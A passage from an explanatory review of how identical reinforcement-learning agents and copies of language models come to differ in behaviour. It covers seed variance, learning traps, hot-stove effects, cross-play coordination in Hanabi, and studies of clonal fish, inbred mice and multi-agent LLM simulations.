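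Nagarajan and colleagues trained deep Q-networks on Breakout, a video game in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball. They let one source of chance vary at a time and trained five networks for each:

| What differed between runs | Standard deviation of final scores, as a share of the average |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| Which past experiences the network learned from at each update | 7% |
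| Rounding errors | 12% |
| Exploratory actions | 17% |
| Chance events in the game | 38% |
| Initial weights | 44% |

The initial weights seem to matter most, but five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, and the difference between initial weights and exploratory actions wasn't statistically significant. The more reliable finding is that every source produced a spread that grew during training. Rounding errors took tens of thousands of steps to change the agents' actions. After that, the agents had different experiences, learned different things from them and became more different still. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a cascading effect.

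Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, tested whether agents that start the same way end up performing similarly. They trained ten pairs of agents on each of five tasks, which involved controlling simulated bodies such as a walking figure. The two agents in a pair shared their initial weights and first experiences, but all later random draws were independent. Scores within pairs barely correlated, so the shared start did little to predict how well an agent would do.

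These two results are compatible. Suppose an outcome depends on whether two coins match. Turning over either coin changes the outcome every time, yet someone who sees only one coin can't guess the outcome better than chance. In the same way, changing the weights can change the result even if the weights alone don't predict it.

In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) found this pattern in small networks similar to language models. They trained 278 networks on statements about the positions of cities, then trained each further on a new geometric task and tested it on unfamiliar combinations of cities. The networks differed only in their seeds, but their test accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%.

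To separate the effects of initial weights and data order, Yang and Park took both from ten seeds and trained a network on each of the 90 new combinations. A seed's original score did not predict how well its weights did with other data orders (a correlation of −0.12) or how well its data order did with other weights (0.02). The best seed's result came from its particular combination of the two. However, they trained each combination only once, so some of the variation may have other causes.

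*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) also varied the two factors separately. It found that they affected behaviour on unfamiliar kinds of data about equally, and that changing either one could shift accuracy there by more than 90 percentage points. Accuracy on familiar data hardly changed.

In a group, an agent's role also depends on its partners. At the doorway, the agent that starts out more insistent than its partner tends to become the stubborn one. An agent whose initial weights make it more insistent than 70% of agents produced by the same algorithm would therefore have only a 70% chance of becoming the stubborn one with a randomly chosen partner, even if luck played no part afterwards.

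### How early luck locks in

Small differences would matter less if later experience corrected them, but the hot-stove effect may prevent this. Denrell and March (2001) described the effect for people and organisations in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. Someone who burns a hand on a stove may avoid all stoves afterwards, and so never learn that most of them are cold. Denrell and March explored whether learning itself could produce caution and resistance to change, which observers usually explain as traits.

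A Q-learner shows the same effect. Suppose one action always earns 0.5 and another earns 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent considers only immediate rewards, both estimates start at 0.5, the learning rate is 0.1 and the temperature is 0.01. If the agent's first try of the risky action earns 0, its estimate for that action falls to 0.45. It then chooses the action with a probability of only 0.7%, so it waits about 150 rounds on average before trying it again. If the first try earns 1, the agent keeps choosing the risky action and soon learns that it sometimes earns 0. It therefore corrects an estimate that is too high much faster than one that is too low.

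*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) shows that the bias remains even if a bad impression only makes an agent try an option less often, rather than avoid it completely. At a temperature of 0.1, the Q-learner in the example keeps trying the risky action, but in the long run it chooses that action in only about 34% of rounds, although both actions earn the same on average.

The hot-stove effect alone would eventually make most agents cautious, because even the lucky ones have a bad run at some point. At the doorway, the other agent's learning makes the difference between the two agents permanent. Once one has learned to insist, the other's best response is to give way, and trying to insist again would only confirm this. More exploration can correct mistaken caution, but to undo the agents' roles it would have to be strong enough to disrupt both agents' behavior.

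Some agents stop learning altogether. In *An Economy of Neural Networks*, Kuriksha (2021) simulates savers whose incomes fluctuate at random. Each saver is a small neural network that decides how much wealth to keep for the next period, and all of them start close to the rule of leaving their savings unchanged. Of five savers that Kuriksha follows in detail, three learned sensible policies and two fell into learning traps:

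- One saver learned to run down its wealth, however much it had. Once it had nothing left, its network's output called for savings below zero. The program replaced this output with zero, the lowest amount allowed, so small changes to the weights no longer changed what the saver did. The learning rule then had nothing to improve on, and the saver stayed without savings for good.
- Another saver accumulated more and more wealth. It could also afford to consume a lot, so its mistakes cost it little satisfaction and led to only tiny corrections.

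These savers don't affect one another, because wages and interest rates are fixed. Different income histories are enough to make otherwise identical savers learn different rules, but their weights and the experiences they learn from also vary at random.

Early experience shifts the odds of each trap. Savers from poor families were more likely to end up saving too much, and those from rich families were more likely to end up with nothing. Kuriksha explains that the savers had learned how to save only at the wealth levels they had experienced. Someone who knew a saver's early wealth could therefore do somewhat better than chance at guessing how the saver would end up, although the savers' networks started out nearly alike.

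### From one lucky round to a specialist

Li (2026), in *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations*, describes how early wins turn identical learners into specialists. Eight learners try to predict a market that can be rising, falling, moving sideways or volatile. In each round, every learner picks one of five prediction methods based on its beliefs about which works best in the current conditions. Only the learner with the best score then updates its beliefs.

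In the first round, the market was rising. Agents 1 and 6 both happened to choose the best method for a rising market, which scores 0.90 on average. Random noise gave Agent 1 a score of 0.97 and Agent 6 a score of 0.88, so Agent 1 won. Li's update rule then raised Agent 1's chance of choosing the same method in the next rising market from one fifth to one third, while Agent 6's chance stayed at one fifth.

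Li also keeps an affinity for each learner, a running record of the conditions in which it has won. The four affinities add up to 1 and start at 0.25 each. Here is how four of the eight learners developed:

| Learner and its eventual speciality | Start | Round 50 | Round 200 | Round 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 0, sideways market | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Agent 1, rising market | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
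| Agent 2, falling market | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Agent 3, volatile market | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.77 |

By round 50, each of these four learners already had its highest affinity for the market it would specialise in, but four are too few to show how often an early lead is reversed.

This outcome is path-dependent, meaning it depends on the order of early events. Li attributes it to competition alone, but the default version also has a bonus that raises a learner's score in its favourite conditions. Li measures specialisation with an index that is 0 if a learner's four affinities are equal and 1 if it has won in only one kind of market. Across six applications, from cryptocurrency prices to air quality, the index averaged 0.75 with the bonus and 0.33 without it. It was 0.13 for learners that picked methods at random, probably because chance wins are never spread perfectly evenly.

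Competition produces some specialisation, but most of it depends on the bonus. Li argues that the bonus only speeds up the process. But all runs lasted 500 rounds, so they don't show whether learners without the bonus would eventually catch up.

### How soon a role shows

Serious failures can show early in training. Bjorck and colleagues trained 40 agents on each task, for 1,000 episodes each. On the walking task, several agents hadn't improved at all by episode 500, and most of these never did. The cause was a network output so extreme that the learning signal almost vanished, much as it did for the saver stuck at zero. All agents seemed to have this problem at first, but most escaped it. One could therefore have predicted most of the failures at episode 500, but not from the initial weights.

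Other differences exist before the usual scores show them. Yang and Park checked their networks at 42 points during the initial training, and ordinary performance never separated the networks that would later do well on the new task from those that wouldn't. But when they took earlier versions of 266 networks, all at the same level of ordinary performance, and trained those on the new task, the results correlated at 0.84 with those of the final versions, so the ranking was already largely settled at that earlier stage.

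Yang and Park also tried a test that needs less computation, in which they read an answer to the new task directly from a network's internal activity before the further training. The top tenth of networks on this test included 7 of the 15 best, compared with 1.5 expected by chance. The test is useful for choosing candidates, but selecting only the top tenth misses more than half of the best networks.

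The bar has a similar problem. Attendance had already settled while agents 39 and 71 were still competing to escape the losing role. Anyone predicting the losers at that point, even from the agents' action probabilities, would have counted two instead of one.

In a short test, an agent can also look stubborn by chance. An agent that chooses by tossing a coin has a 1 in 16 chance of choosing the same action five times in a row. If all 101 agents at the bar tossed coins, about six of them would look perfectly stubborn over five rounds. Over ten rounds, the expected number falls to 0.2.

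*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) measured how much this kind of noise can matter. The study trained 60 agents to find a ball in small mazes, then tested each agent three more times without further training. By one measure, an agent had learned the task if its success rate passed a threshold in two consecutive tests. About 76% of the variation in this yes-or-no verdict came from chance during testing rather than from real differences between agents.

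Agents near a threshold can easily be classified either way. This includes agents with a preference gap near 0.9, the cutoff for calling an agent stubborn, if an observer has to estimate the gap from a few actions. It is safer to report the estimated gap itself and to repeat the test on the same agent with learning switched off.

### How many runs it takes

It takes repeated runs to find out how often a disposition arises. If it arises in a share p of runs, the probability that it does not appear in any of n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a disposition that arises in 5% of runs, the probability that it does not appear in five runs is 0.95⁵, or 77%. It takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

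| Share of runs with the disposition | Chance that five runs all miss it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 5 |
| 20% | 33% | 14 |
| 10% | 59% | 29 |
| 5% | 77% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |

For a 95% chance of seeing a rare disposition at least once, a researcher needs roughly 3/p runs, where p is the probability that a run produces it. Measuring how common the disposition is takes many more runs. Estimating a share of 5% to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, would take about 460.

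Patterson and colleagues found that about 5% of a deep Q-network's runs on a small navigation task went very badly. A set of ten runs therefore had a 60% chance of containing no bad run. In their example, all ten runs did well, which led them to overestimate the average performance and underestimate the variation.

Small samples have long been common in the field, and in 2017 researchers often averaged fewer than five runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, a paper from that year, reports ten runs of one algorithm on a simulated running task, with identical settings but different seeds. When the runs were split into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves differed significantly, as if they came from different algorithms.

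The arithmetic also shows how strong the evidence is for splits among deep networks. Rachum and colleagues found a hierarchy in all 300 of their populations, so exceptions probably occur in no more than 1% of runs. Mao and Perrault checked which agent took which role for only one seed. If that seed shows a split, the result shows only, at the same confidence level, that splits occur in at least 5% of runs.

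The sample size here is the number of separately trained groups, so adding agents to each group can't replace training more groups. A run with 101 agents doesn't provide 101 independent observations, because the agents' roles depend on one another. For example, if one agent is the undecided one, the other hundred aren't.

### When the average describes no agent

Even with enough runs, an average can mislead. Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 deep Q-networks to drive an underpowered car up a hill. The average score was about −425, but most agents scored around −450 and a smaller group around −250. If every agent scored exactly −450 or −250, that average would mean one in eight scored −250 and none scored −425.

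After an attendance of 50, the agents go to the bar half the time on average, but only agent 71 of the 101 individually goes at that rate. If the group had split with no one left undecided, no agent would have matched the average.

Error bars don't show how many agents are stubborn. A confidence interval shows how precisely researchers know the average, and it shrinks as they add runs, however different the agents are. A tolerance interval gives a range that contains, say, 90% of all the agents an algorithm would produce. It doesn't shrink to zero with more runs, so it still shows how widely the agents vary. But if half the agents always go and half never do, the interval runs from 0 to 1, about the same as if the agents were spread evenly over that range.

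Dispositions are therefore better shown by plotting one point per agent, separately for each situation, and listing how many agents took each role in each run. The points show whether the agents form separate groups, and the counts show whether the mix of roles is stable from run to run.

Leaving out extreme runs can remove the agents of interest. Some researchers report an interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of runs before averaging. A disposition that arises in 5% of runs and leads to the lowest scores would disappear from the results. Patterson and colleagues saw agents like this in a task that requires walking past a cliff. A few learned to jump off immediately in every episode, and others always got stuck in a corner.

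## Is stubbornness a lasting trait or a role in one group?

An agent that always insists on going first through one doorway might do the same at every doorway, with any partner. Stubbornness would then be a lasting trait acquired in training. Or the agent might insist only because its current partner gives way, and it would soon behave differently with another. In that case, stubbornness is a role that ends when the pair splits up.

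While a pair stays together, a stubborn agent behaves the same way whether its stubbornness is a lasting trait or a role in that pair. After insisting for a million rounds, it is disposed to insist in either case. A researcher can tell the two apart only by changing the partner or the task.

It also matters whether the agent keeps learning. With learning switched off, a doorway agent that can't recognise its partners insists as often with a new partner as with the old one, because its policy hasn't changed. Any disposition would count as a lasting trait under that test, so the tests are more informative when learning continues.

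### Testing the two readings at the doorway

| Test | If stubbornness is a trait | If stubbornness is a role |
|---|---|---|
| Pair two agents that insist | Both go on insisting and collide | They stop colliding, and one of them ends up giving way |
| Pair two agents that give way | Both go on giving way | One of them starts to insist |
| Give the agent a different task | It insists there too | Its behaviour at the doorway is no guide |
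| Train the agent with others, then return it to its old partner | It insists again | The pair may settle the other way round |

Pairing a stubborn agent with an untrained partner is a poor way to test whether stubbornness is a lasting trait or a role in one group. The partner would probably learn to give way, so the agent would stay stubborn in either case.

Suppose two Q-learners face the doorway rewards used earlier. If only one agent insists, it gets 3 and the other gets 1. Each gets 2 if both give way and 0 if both insist. The temperature is 0.25, the learning rate is 0.1 and later rewards don't count. In a settled pair, the insisting agent has estimates of about 3 for insisting and 2 for giving way. The yielding agent has estimates of about 0 for insisting and 1 for giving way.

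Two insisting agents lose their stubbornness when they meet, so it was a role in one group rather than a lasting trait. Each collision lowers both agents' estimates of the value of insisting by a tenth. After four collisions, these estimates are just below 2, and both agents choose almost at random until chance separates them again.

Two yielding agents change much more slowly. Each now gets 2 for giving way instead of 1, so its estimate for giving way rises towards 2. Insisting would earn 3, but the agent's estimate for insisting stays near 0 until it tries insisting, which is the hot-stove effect again. Once the estimates have settled, each agent insists in fewer than one round in 2,000, and a single success raises its estimate for insisting only to about 0.3. Giving way looks like a trait for thousands of rounds, although it came from the same contest that made another agent stubborn.

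### Teams that fail with strangers

Experiments that regroup stubborn and yielding learners in this way seem to be rare. Researchers who study cooperation often run a related test, called cross-play, in which agents play with partners from a different training run, usually with learning switched off. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the cross-play score for two runs as the average result of pairing each run's first player with the other run's second player. They compare it with the self-play score, which agents get with their training partners.

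At the doorway, cross-play, which pairs agents from different runs, would cancel the benefit of having roles. Suppose the left agent insists in half of all runs and the right agent insists in the other half. With their own partners, the agents average 2 each. If two runs settled the same way, the mixed pairs also average 2. If they settled in opposite ways, both agents in one mixed pair insist, collide and get 0, while both agents in the other give way and get 2 each. The average over all combinations of runs is 1.5, the same as for two agents that toss coins.

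In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) showed how large the loss can be in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players build five stacks, one for each colour, and score up to 25 points. They see their partner's cards but not their own, so they depend on hints about colour and rank.

Agents that train together often turn hints into a private code. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to make the partner play its first card from the left. Hu and colleagues found a mismatch in which one agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and its new partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

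Hu and colleagues trained 12 models with each of four methods, using four network designs and three seeds per design:

| Training method | Average score with own partner | Average score with partners from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

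In the extra task, the agent predicts whether a card is playable, which encourages it to rely on what hints literally reveal. Used alone, this task raised cross-play scores slightly more than Other-Play did.

A score of 2.52 means that agents kept using their codes with partners that couldn't read them. The codes therefore count as traits under the test with learning switched off, but as traits of a team. In self-play one learner controls both players, so the partners don't split into a stubborn one and a yielding one. Instead, teams from different runs differ from each other, as when one pair of walkers keeps left and another keeps right.

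### Removing the arbitrary choices

The Other-Play training method discourages agents from making such arbitrary choices. In each practice game, the program relabels the colours at random and separately for each agent, so "blue" for one agent may be "red" for the other. A code that depends on a particular colour no longer works, so the agent has to find a policy that does well however its partner labels the colours. The method maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all relabelings φ that leave the game unchanged, where J is the expected score and π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies.

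In a smaller game, two strangers each pick one of ten levers. They score 1 point if they pick the same one of the first nine, and 0.9 if they both pick the tenth. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the first nine levers, but which one varies between runs, so agents from different runs match only about one time in nine. Agents trained with Other-Play choose the tenth lever, because it is the only one that can't be mistaken for another when the levers are relabelled.

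Hu and colleagues also had 20 members of a board game club play Hanabi with two agents. The players averaged 15.75 points with an agent trained by Other-Play and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent. But Other-Play doesn't remove every code. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which still works when the colours are swapped.

Other-Play also needs a list of the game's symmetries, which can be hard to find. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by training agents in levels, where each agent learns to play with the one below it. Hu and colleagues had tried a version of this without success, but Cui and colleagues trained all levels at the same time and got competitive scores. In *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025), agents discover useful symmetries themselves, which also improves cross-play.

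More exploration can have a similar effect. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) studies cooperative games in which each agent sees only part of the situation. It proves that agents with tables, learning by an idealised, smooth rule, reach the same joint policy from any starting point if the reward for acting randomly is large enough. Their cross-play score then equals their self-play score. The doorway agents behave in much the same way above the critical temperature, where any initial difference dies out. In experiments with deep networks, the strength of this reward had a very large effect on cross-play scores. A stronger reward often lowered self-play scores, but making the policies less random after training could recover much of the loss.

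Tests of this kind usually pair agents from one laboratory that differ only in their seed and sometimes their network design. Wolski and colleagues checked whether this makes the tests too easy. They varied details such as the discount factor and how initial weights were drawn, and kept 11 versions of Other-Play that performed well enough with their own partners. In the cooperative game Yokai, agents averaged 4.89 with partners they had not trained with from the same version, and 4.85 with partners from another version. The details made no measurable difference, but the result covers one game and one training method.

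### A convention that changes only through training

Cross-play is usually run with learning switched off, so it can't show how quickly agents would adapt to new partners. *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (Köster, McKee and colleagues, 2020) comes closer to testing this. Twenty-four agents, each with its own network, replant and eat coloured berries. Berries ripen faster when more of them have the same colour, so all the agents benefit from agreeing on one. But the agents aren't identical learners, because their rewards differ. Each gets 2 for a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other.

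In a long training run, 11 agents preferred red, and the rest preferred three other colours. At first, each group planted the colour it preferred. Later the agents that preferred blue, and then those that preferred yellow, learned to plant red. So an agent's planting habit could change when the others' behaviour made a different habit more rewarding, as one would expect if stubbornness is a role in one group.

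In another experiment, Köster and colleagues trained 12 networks and drew 24 players from them at random for each episode, so the majority's colour was sometimes red and sometimes another. The networks did not learn to recognise the majority and agree on its colour within an episode, although they had a memory that made this possible in principle. Their convention was stored in their weights and changed only slowly, over many episodes.

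The same habit can therefore look like a trait within an episode and like a role over a whole training run. The experiment is only indirect evidence about stubborn agents, because Köster and colleagues measured how mixed the berry colours were across the whole field, not whether individual agents kept their habits in a new group. The networks also met a new mixture in every episode, so none had a stable group in which to acquire a role.

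### How biologists measure personality

Biologists describe an animal's personality by how consistently it differs from others. They observe each individual several times and calculate repeatability:

repeatability = variance between individuals / (variance between individuals + variance within individuals)

Repeatability is 0 if all individuals behave alike on average, and 1 if each individual always does the same thing but individuals differ from one another.

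Repeatability can be measured for learning agents too, but its value depends on what counts as one observation. At a temperature of 0.45, one doorway agent insists 76% of the time and the other 24%. If each observation is a single action, repeatability is 0.27, because most of the variation is within each agent. If each observation is the share of insisting over 100 rounds, repeatability is 0.97, because averaging removes most of that variation. Comparing repeatabilities from different studies is therefore risky unless the observations are similar.

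An agent that keeps one role in one group throughout a study scores as high on repeatability as an agent with a lasting trait. To tell the two apart, biologists need to compare individuals that live alone with individuals in groups, or change the groups.

### Identical fish, raised alone

The Amazon molly is an all-female fish whose offspring are clones of their mother. In *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017) separated some mollies at birth and others after 7 or 28 days with siblings. At seven weeks, they measured how far each fish swam in four five-minute tests. Consistent differences between individuals accounted for about 30% of the variation, even among fish that had never had direct contact with another. Living with siblings didn't increase that share. Lasting differences can therefore arise without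 fish taking on different roles in a group.

Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues photographed 26 isolated mollies every three seconds during the day for ten weeks (*The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*, 2022). On the first day of life, the repeatability of hourly swimming speed was already 0.65. Differences between the fish grew over the following weeks, and a fish's speed in the first week predicted its speed in the tenth. In a learning program, the closest parallel would be a difference in initial weights that later experience enlarges.

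The fish may have been less alike at birth than their genes suggest. Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues (*Born This Way*, 2026) tracked 107 mollies for four weeks. Differences between mothers explained 66% of the variation in swimming speed, and differences between individuals explained only a further 6%. For time spent near a refuge, mothers explained 2% and individuals 27%. Laskowski and colleagues had found no effect of the mother, but their 26 fish came from only eight mothers. Gallagher and colleagues think their larger sample better separates the effect of the mother from individual differences, so some of what earlier studies counted as individuality may have been differences between mothers.

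Gallagher and colleagues also raised some of the fish in water that carried a predator's scent. These fish swam more slowly and stayed closer to the refuge, but they differed from one another as much as the fish in unscented water did. Each fish lived in only one kind of water, so this isn't quite the task-change test from the doorway example. A fish that hides more than others in unscented water might not do so in scented water.

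### Identical mice, living together

Mice that share a home also become less alike in their behavior. In an experiment published in 2013, Freund and colleagues kept 40 inbred female mice in one large enclosure for three months and tracked their movements with antennas. They measured cumulative roaming entropy, which is high for mice that spread their time evenly over the whole enclosure. By the end, the variance of this measure across mice was 22 times as large as in the first of four periods. Science in the Classroom's *New neurons stand out from the crowd* reprints the paper with explanations.

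That figure makes the divergence look larger than it was. The measure is cumulative, so the variance would have grown 16-fold even if each mouse's level had never changed. The mice did grow more different, but by much less than a factor of 22. *Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice* instead reports nightly averages, for 38 mice over 12 weeks, and the variance between individuals still increased.

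*Social interactions impact on the dopaminergic system and drive individuality* (Torquet, Marti and colleagues, 2018) describes the most direct test of whether stubbornness is a lasting trait or a role in one group. Groups of inbred male mice lived together, but each mouse had to enter a small maze alone to drink. In one phase, one arm of the maze offered sugar water and the other plain water, and the researchers swapped the bottles every few days. Most mice followed the sugar at least some of the time, but 19 out of 86 almost always went to the same arm. Torquet and colleagues call these mice low switchers, and a learning agent that behaved this way would be called stubborn.

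While the groups stayed together, mice largely kept their rank on measures such as time spent alone and leading or following in chases, even when the drinks changed. The researchers then regrouped 29 mice, putting the low switchers from two enclosures in one group and the high switchers in another. Three weeks later, both new groups again contained low, intermediate and high switchers, and a mouse's earlier switching didn't predict its later switching.

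The result is close to what the role reading predicts for two insisting agents at a doorway. Each mouse chose alone, so the result also shows that a role can affect behaviour when no partner is present. But the sample was small and could have missed a weak link between old and new habits. Regrouping also moved some mice into an unfamiliar enclosure and left others at home, which affected how much they switched, so their new companions may not explain the whole change.

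A physical trace of a habit doesn't show whether the habit will last. Low switchers had more active dopamine neurons, which help the brain learn from rewards. After the regrouping, the activity of these neurons differed between the mice that had moved and those that had stayed. Similarly, a network's weights store a habit, but further training can overwrite it.

The fish and the mice suggest that a difference between individuals can be either a lasting trait or a role in one group, depending on how it arose. If it arose in isolation, it doesn't depend on partners, so there is no reason to expect it to disappear when they do, but if it arose from competition, it may last only as long as the group does. The savers in Kuriksha's simulation would fit the first case, like the fish, and the agents at the bar would probably fit the second, like the mice.

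Govoni and colleagues argue that researchers could use reinforcement learning to study such questions but mostly neglect them. Engineers usually treat differences between training runs as noise to average out. When they do want variety, they often reward it directly, which doesn't explain how it arises in nature. In multi-agent work, they often have all agents share one set of weights, which limits how much the agents can differ. Govoni and colleagues have found varied strategies in their own evolutionary simulations, but nobody has tested whether the same variety would appear if each agent learned for itself.

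### How far apart are two policies?

Behavioural distance measures compare agents' policies directly. In the doorway example, a simple distance is the difference between two agents' probabilities of insisting. Averaging this difference over all pairs of agents gives one number for the whole group. *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang and Lawry, 2026) describes an established measure of this kind, called system neural diversity.

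The average distance between pairs of agents can hide the agent that matters most. At the bar, after an attendance of 50, 50 agents always go, 50 never go, and one tosses a coin and always loses. The average distance is 0.505. It is also 0.505 when 100 agents split into two equal groups with nobody undecided.

Averages within a group also miss differences between groups. The distance between two walkers who both keep left is zero, as is the distance between two who both keep right, but a walker from one pair always collides with a walker from the other. A large distance, though, may not matter if it concerns situations the agents never encounter.

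A large distance also doesn't show that the agents are of different kinds. Wang and Lawry put two agents in the same structural type if swapping them, with matching changes to states, actions and observations, would leave the score of every possible set of policies unchanged. The two doorway agents are of the same type even when one always insists and the other never does. But the type describes an agent's position in the game, so it can't show whether the agent would keep insisting elsewhere.

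To test whether stubbornness is a trait or a role, a researcher could record each agent's policy with one partner, let it learn with another, and record it again. Agents' dispositions are closer to traits if the agents change less between partners than they differ from one another, and closer to roles if they change as much as they differ. The answer may also depend on how long they learn with the new partner. In the doorway example, a few rounds would be enough to change two agents that both insist, while two that both yield might need thousands.

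## Do copies of one language model develop different dispositions?

Copies of one language model can act differently for as long as they read different text. But there is little evidence that copies with the same prompt develop lasting dispositions just by interacting. In most experiments that report distinct types or roles, the agents had different personalities, tastes or models from the start.

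The Q-learners at the bar each stored their experience in a separate value table, and Mao and Perrault's seven agents each trained their own adapter. Language-model agents in a group usually have no separate table or adapter. They all run on the same network, and its weights stay fixed while they interact.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses the softmax rule and a temperature to compute a probability for every possible next token, then draws one at random. Two copies that read the same text compute the same probabilities, apart from rounding errors. If they act differently, the cause must be the random draw or a difference in their prompts or in the history they have read, such as a list of their own past moves.

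Suppose two copies meet at the doorway, and each insists half the time. In the first round, one happens to insist and the other gives way. If the program adds a record of each copy's result to that copy's next prompt, the copies read different text, and their probabilities of insisting can diverge. The record serves the same purpose as a value table but is much easier to remove. If the program deletes both records, the copies are identical again, and if it swaps them, the copies swap roles.

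### How much copies differ by chance

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a baseline for the variation that random sampling alone produces. The researchers tested nine models on one-round games, including a version of the El Farol bar problem. They told each model which action it had publicly announced and what the other players had announced, then asked what it would actually do. They asked each question five times at a temperature of 1.

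Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer all five times in 93% of cases, GPT-5 in 61%, and Qwen3-30B, the smallest Qwen model in the study, in only 22%. The average over all nine models was 62%. These figures are approximate, because a breakdown by game shows unanimous answers in at least 70% of cases for every game, which doesn't fit the 62% average.

A model can give the same answer five times without being certain. In a game with two actions, a model that picks one of them 90% of the time gives five identical answers in 59% of cases.

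These differences are not dispositions, because each answer came from a separate call without memory of the others. A copy that gave an unusual answer once was no more likely to give it again. A disposition can form only if a difference in one round carries over into the next.

### Ten agents on a grid

*Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality Through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2024) ran ten agents on one Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. The agents started without a personality or memories, at random places on a 50 × 50 grid. Their prompts differed only in the agent's ID and position. The agents kept written memories, which carried differences between them forward.

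At each of 100 steps, every agent wrote a message to any agents within five squares, rewrote the summary of its situation that served as its memory, and chose whether to move or stay.

Takata and colleagues gave the agents a 93-question personality test, the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, which sorts people into 16 types. At the start, nine agents had the same type and the tenth differed by one letter. After 100 steps, the ten agents fell into five types. In ten further simulations without messages, the agents ended up with fewer types than in simulations with messages, so communication seems to have added to the differences.

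Sampling noise probably doesn't explain the result, because eight of the ten agents had answered all 93 questions identically at the start. But on three of the test's four scales, the agents began close to the midpoint, where a few changed answers can change an agent's type. Each agent also took the test with its memory in the prompt. The result therefore shows that 100 steps of different text changed the model's answers, but it doesn't show that the ten agents developed lasting personalities.

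The agents' movements are better evidence of a disposition. Agents that had met others often chose to stay where they were, while agents that had met nobody rarely did. One agent met others only at the first step but kept choosing to stay. Its memory may have preserved the effect of that meeting, but this is one agent in one run. Swapping two agents' memories would test this directly, because their habits should also swap if memory preserves them.

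Contact also made agents more alike. One agent invented three hashtags at the first step, a neighbour adopted them, and a third agent picked them up when it joined the group. The agents' memories varied widely, but agents that exchanged messages wrote similar ones.

### Guessing a number together

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) tested more directly whether copies keep distinct roles. Ten GPT-4.1 agents each guessed a number from 0 to 50, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents didn't see one another's guesses or know how many others there were. After each round they learned only whether the sum was too high or too low.

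Ten agents that always guess the same number as each other can only produce sums that are multiples of ten. If the target is 173, their sum goes from 250 to 120 and back up to 180 or 190, but never hits the target. To hit 173, some agents have to guess higher than others. Riedl notes that groups of people reliably solve this task by taking on different roles.

Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts, all at a temperature of 1:

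- The plain prompt gave every agent the same instructions and a list of its own past guesses.
- The persona prompt added an invented person to each agent, with a name, job and character.
- The third prompt kept the personas and also told agents to consider what the others might guess.

To look for roles, Riedl fitted statistical models to each group's guesses. He tested whether some agents consistently guessed higher than others, and whether agents changed their guesses at different rates. He counted a group as differentiated if either test was significant at the 5% level, so up to about 10% of groups could count by chance.

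Many groups showed differentiation, but how often depended heavily on the prompt. It was more common when agents had personas, and most common when they were also prompted to consider the other agents. Only the personas produced stable preferences. Riedl attributes the differences under the plain prompt to noise and temporary drift from random sampling.

An agent that merely adjusts faster than the others could appear to have a role, and Riedl found different rates of adjustment in 32% of groups. In further tests, Riedl removed trends over time and shuffled the guesses, either among agents or in blocks of rounds. Riedl concludes that the groups had both different rates and stable identities, and that the rates alone can't explain how the agents' guesses complemented one another.

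In the experiment, every agent told to think about the others also had a persona, so it isn't clear whether that instruction alone would make identical copies behave differently. Riedl thinks the instruction turned small differences between personas into self-reinforcing roles. All three prompts also told agents to start with the midpoint of the range, which made their early guesses more alike.

Raising the temperature from 0 to 1, which makes the model's output more random, increased the groups' odds of reaching the target by about 50% in 7,150 preliminary trials with a simpler prompt and no personas. But a group can reach the target through a lucky combination of guesses without any agent having a lasting role. In the main experiment, the three prompts led to similar success rates, although they produced very different amounts of differentiation among the agents.

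### Differences that the simulation supplies

*Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents lock into a stable division of labour. The study simulated a village of 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents that produced three goods for 30 rounds, with five seeds per condition. The lock-in score, which has a maximum of 1, reached 0.972 when all agents began with equal skills and 0.985 when different groups began with different skills.

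Even the agents with equal skills weren't identical. The program gave each one random tastes for the three goods and a random degree of moral strictness. Twelve agents belonged to one of two families, and six had no family. Agents also got better at producing a good the more time they spent on it, so any early lean towards one good tended to grow, whatever the language model contributed.

The score is hard to interpret because Ji and colleagues define it in two ways. One definition compares an agent's skills with how it divides its labour. By this measure, an agent that starts with equal skills and always splits its time equally scores a perfect 1 without specialising.

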